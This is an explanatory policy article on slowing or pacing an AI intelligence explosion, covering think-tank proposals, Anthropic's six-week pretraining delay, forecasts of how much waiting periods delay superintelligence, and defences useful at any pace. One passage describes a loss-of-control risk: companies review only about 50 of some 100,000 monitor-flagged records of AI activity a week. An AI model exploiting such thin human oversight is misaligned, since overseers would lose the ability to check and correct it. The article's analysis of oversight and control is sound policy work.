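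The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, breaks the reasoning behind the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that the option to pace it is a good response. IFP finds empirical support for the first, though it thinks automation's effect on the speed of progress is much less clear. The other two rest mostly on qualitative arguments. IFP still recommends preparing, partly because a public that felt unprotected after an accident might demand something much cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

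IFP also thinks that "pacing" is too vague to be a policy. In its version, experts would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff from that research to safety research, to defences such as better computer security, or to spreading existing AI more widely. AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

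This would keep many of the benefits of AI, but putting more effort into spreading it could make the slower dangers worse. Existing models can help hackers, and organisations can become dependent on them without further progress. Prioritising uses that strengthen defences would be safer than encouraging every kind of adoption.

Chan and colleagues put more emphasis on controlling the research itself. They want governments to find out how much AI research companies have automated, for example through standard reports and independent inspectors who work inside the companies. They also want governments to develop ways to constrain an explosion, such as limits on how much capabilities may increase in a given period, or procedures for stopping particular research jobs in a data centre. Finally, they want governments to prepare society for the effects, partly by rehearsing their response in war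 games.

Such powers have dangers of their own. Chan and colleagues warn that with badly designed rules, a government could slow down every company except one it favoured. That would create the excessive concentration of power the policy was meant to prevent. IFP likewise wants to avoid any new regulator that officials or companies could easily misuse.

### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

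On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

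Delaying an Anthropic model may hardly affect when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median forecast from the AI Futures Project that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and AI agents can keep running experiments and improving existing models, and the delayed model can benefit from what they learn.

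The forecasters expect more from another of Amodei's proposals, a waiting period before a company may use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He suggests that the law initially require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted 14 days as an experiment. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, while Lifland gives figures for two earlier milestones.

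| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All of these figures come from versions of the same model of AI progress, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. For the 14-day wait, Lifland assumes that companies keep to it throughout the takeoff. For the longer wait, he assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. If small improvements were exempt, a company could avoid much of the delay by improving its models in many small steps.

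A waiting period would be more useful against runaway growth than these delays suggest, because it sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out singular growth. But it could still allow explosive growth. With a 60-day wait, at most about six generations could follow one another in a year, and if each were twice as capable as the last, capability would grow 64-fold.

People also disagree about whether measures of this size are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligence safe could take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. His group expects automated AI research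 in 2027, which makes a delay of a few months look especially small.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can tell whether Anthropic has slowed down at all. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and the company decides which work counts as safety research and is exempt from the 14-day wait. Anthropic also told investors about the delay in October, before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement to investors would be a legal risk. The independent evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit could check such promises if they have enough access and can publish their findings.

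The forecast of two or three days also leaves out what Anthropic does with the six weeks. Diario TI reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. This work will have been worthwhile if it stops someone from stealing a model that could help make biological weapons, even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would.

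### What is worth doing at any speed

The value of a policy depends partly on which number in the equation it changes. In an example that again starts with a 20% chance of an explosion, one policy cuts that chance to 5%. Another leaves it at 20% but improves defences, which reduces the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 22.5% if an explosion happens and halves the risk if one doesn't.

| Risk without an explosion, before any policy | Total risk if an explosion becomes less likely | Total risk with better defences |
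|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 6% | 6.5% |
| 0.1% | about 1.6% | about 4.5% |

Someone who rejects the necessity claim has about equal reason to support either policy, while someone who accepts it should strongly prefer to prevent an intelligence explosion. But better defences reduce the risk whether or not the claim is true, so people can start building them before they settle the argument.

Defences against biological and cyber attacks are the clearest example of measures that are useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. Faster vaccine production would save lives in a natural pandemic, and hospitals and power companies need better computer security in any case. IFP recommends investing in both. Protecting model weights also helps, because a thief could misuse a stolen model even if AI never improved again. Legal limits on how governments use AI are useful too, since automated surveillance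 and policing don't require an intelligence explosion.

Independent inspection and incident reports are also useful at any pace of progress. Pistillo and colleagues argue that handing AI research to AI agents could lead to a loss of control without an intelligence explosion, because people are checking less and less of the agents' work. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report how much of the reviewing and decision-making they have given to AI. Regulators could use those reports to find weak supervision long before research accelerated dramatically.

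IFP also proposes giving the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, so that it has enough experts to judge what companies tell it. Officials who understood the leading models would be better prepared for an intelligence explosion, and could also advise on pandemics, cyber attacks and ordinary product failures.

Other measures, such as plans for stopping automated research in a particular data centre, are mainly useful if research accelerates a great deal. They still take fairly little effort to prepare, and a government can keep a plan without using it. Long compulsory pauses are harder to justify to someone who thinks an explosion is very unlikely, since they delay benefits whether or not the danger is real. A waiting period falls in between, because how much it slows research depends on how much AI contributes. Keeping a new model out of the laboratory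 for two months makes little difference if the model would have added little to the research.
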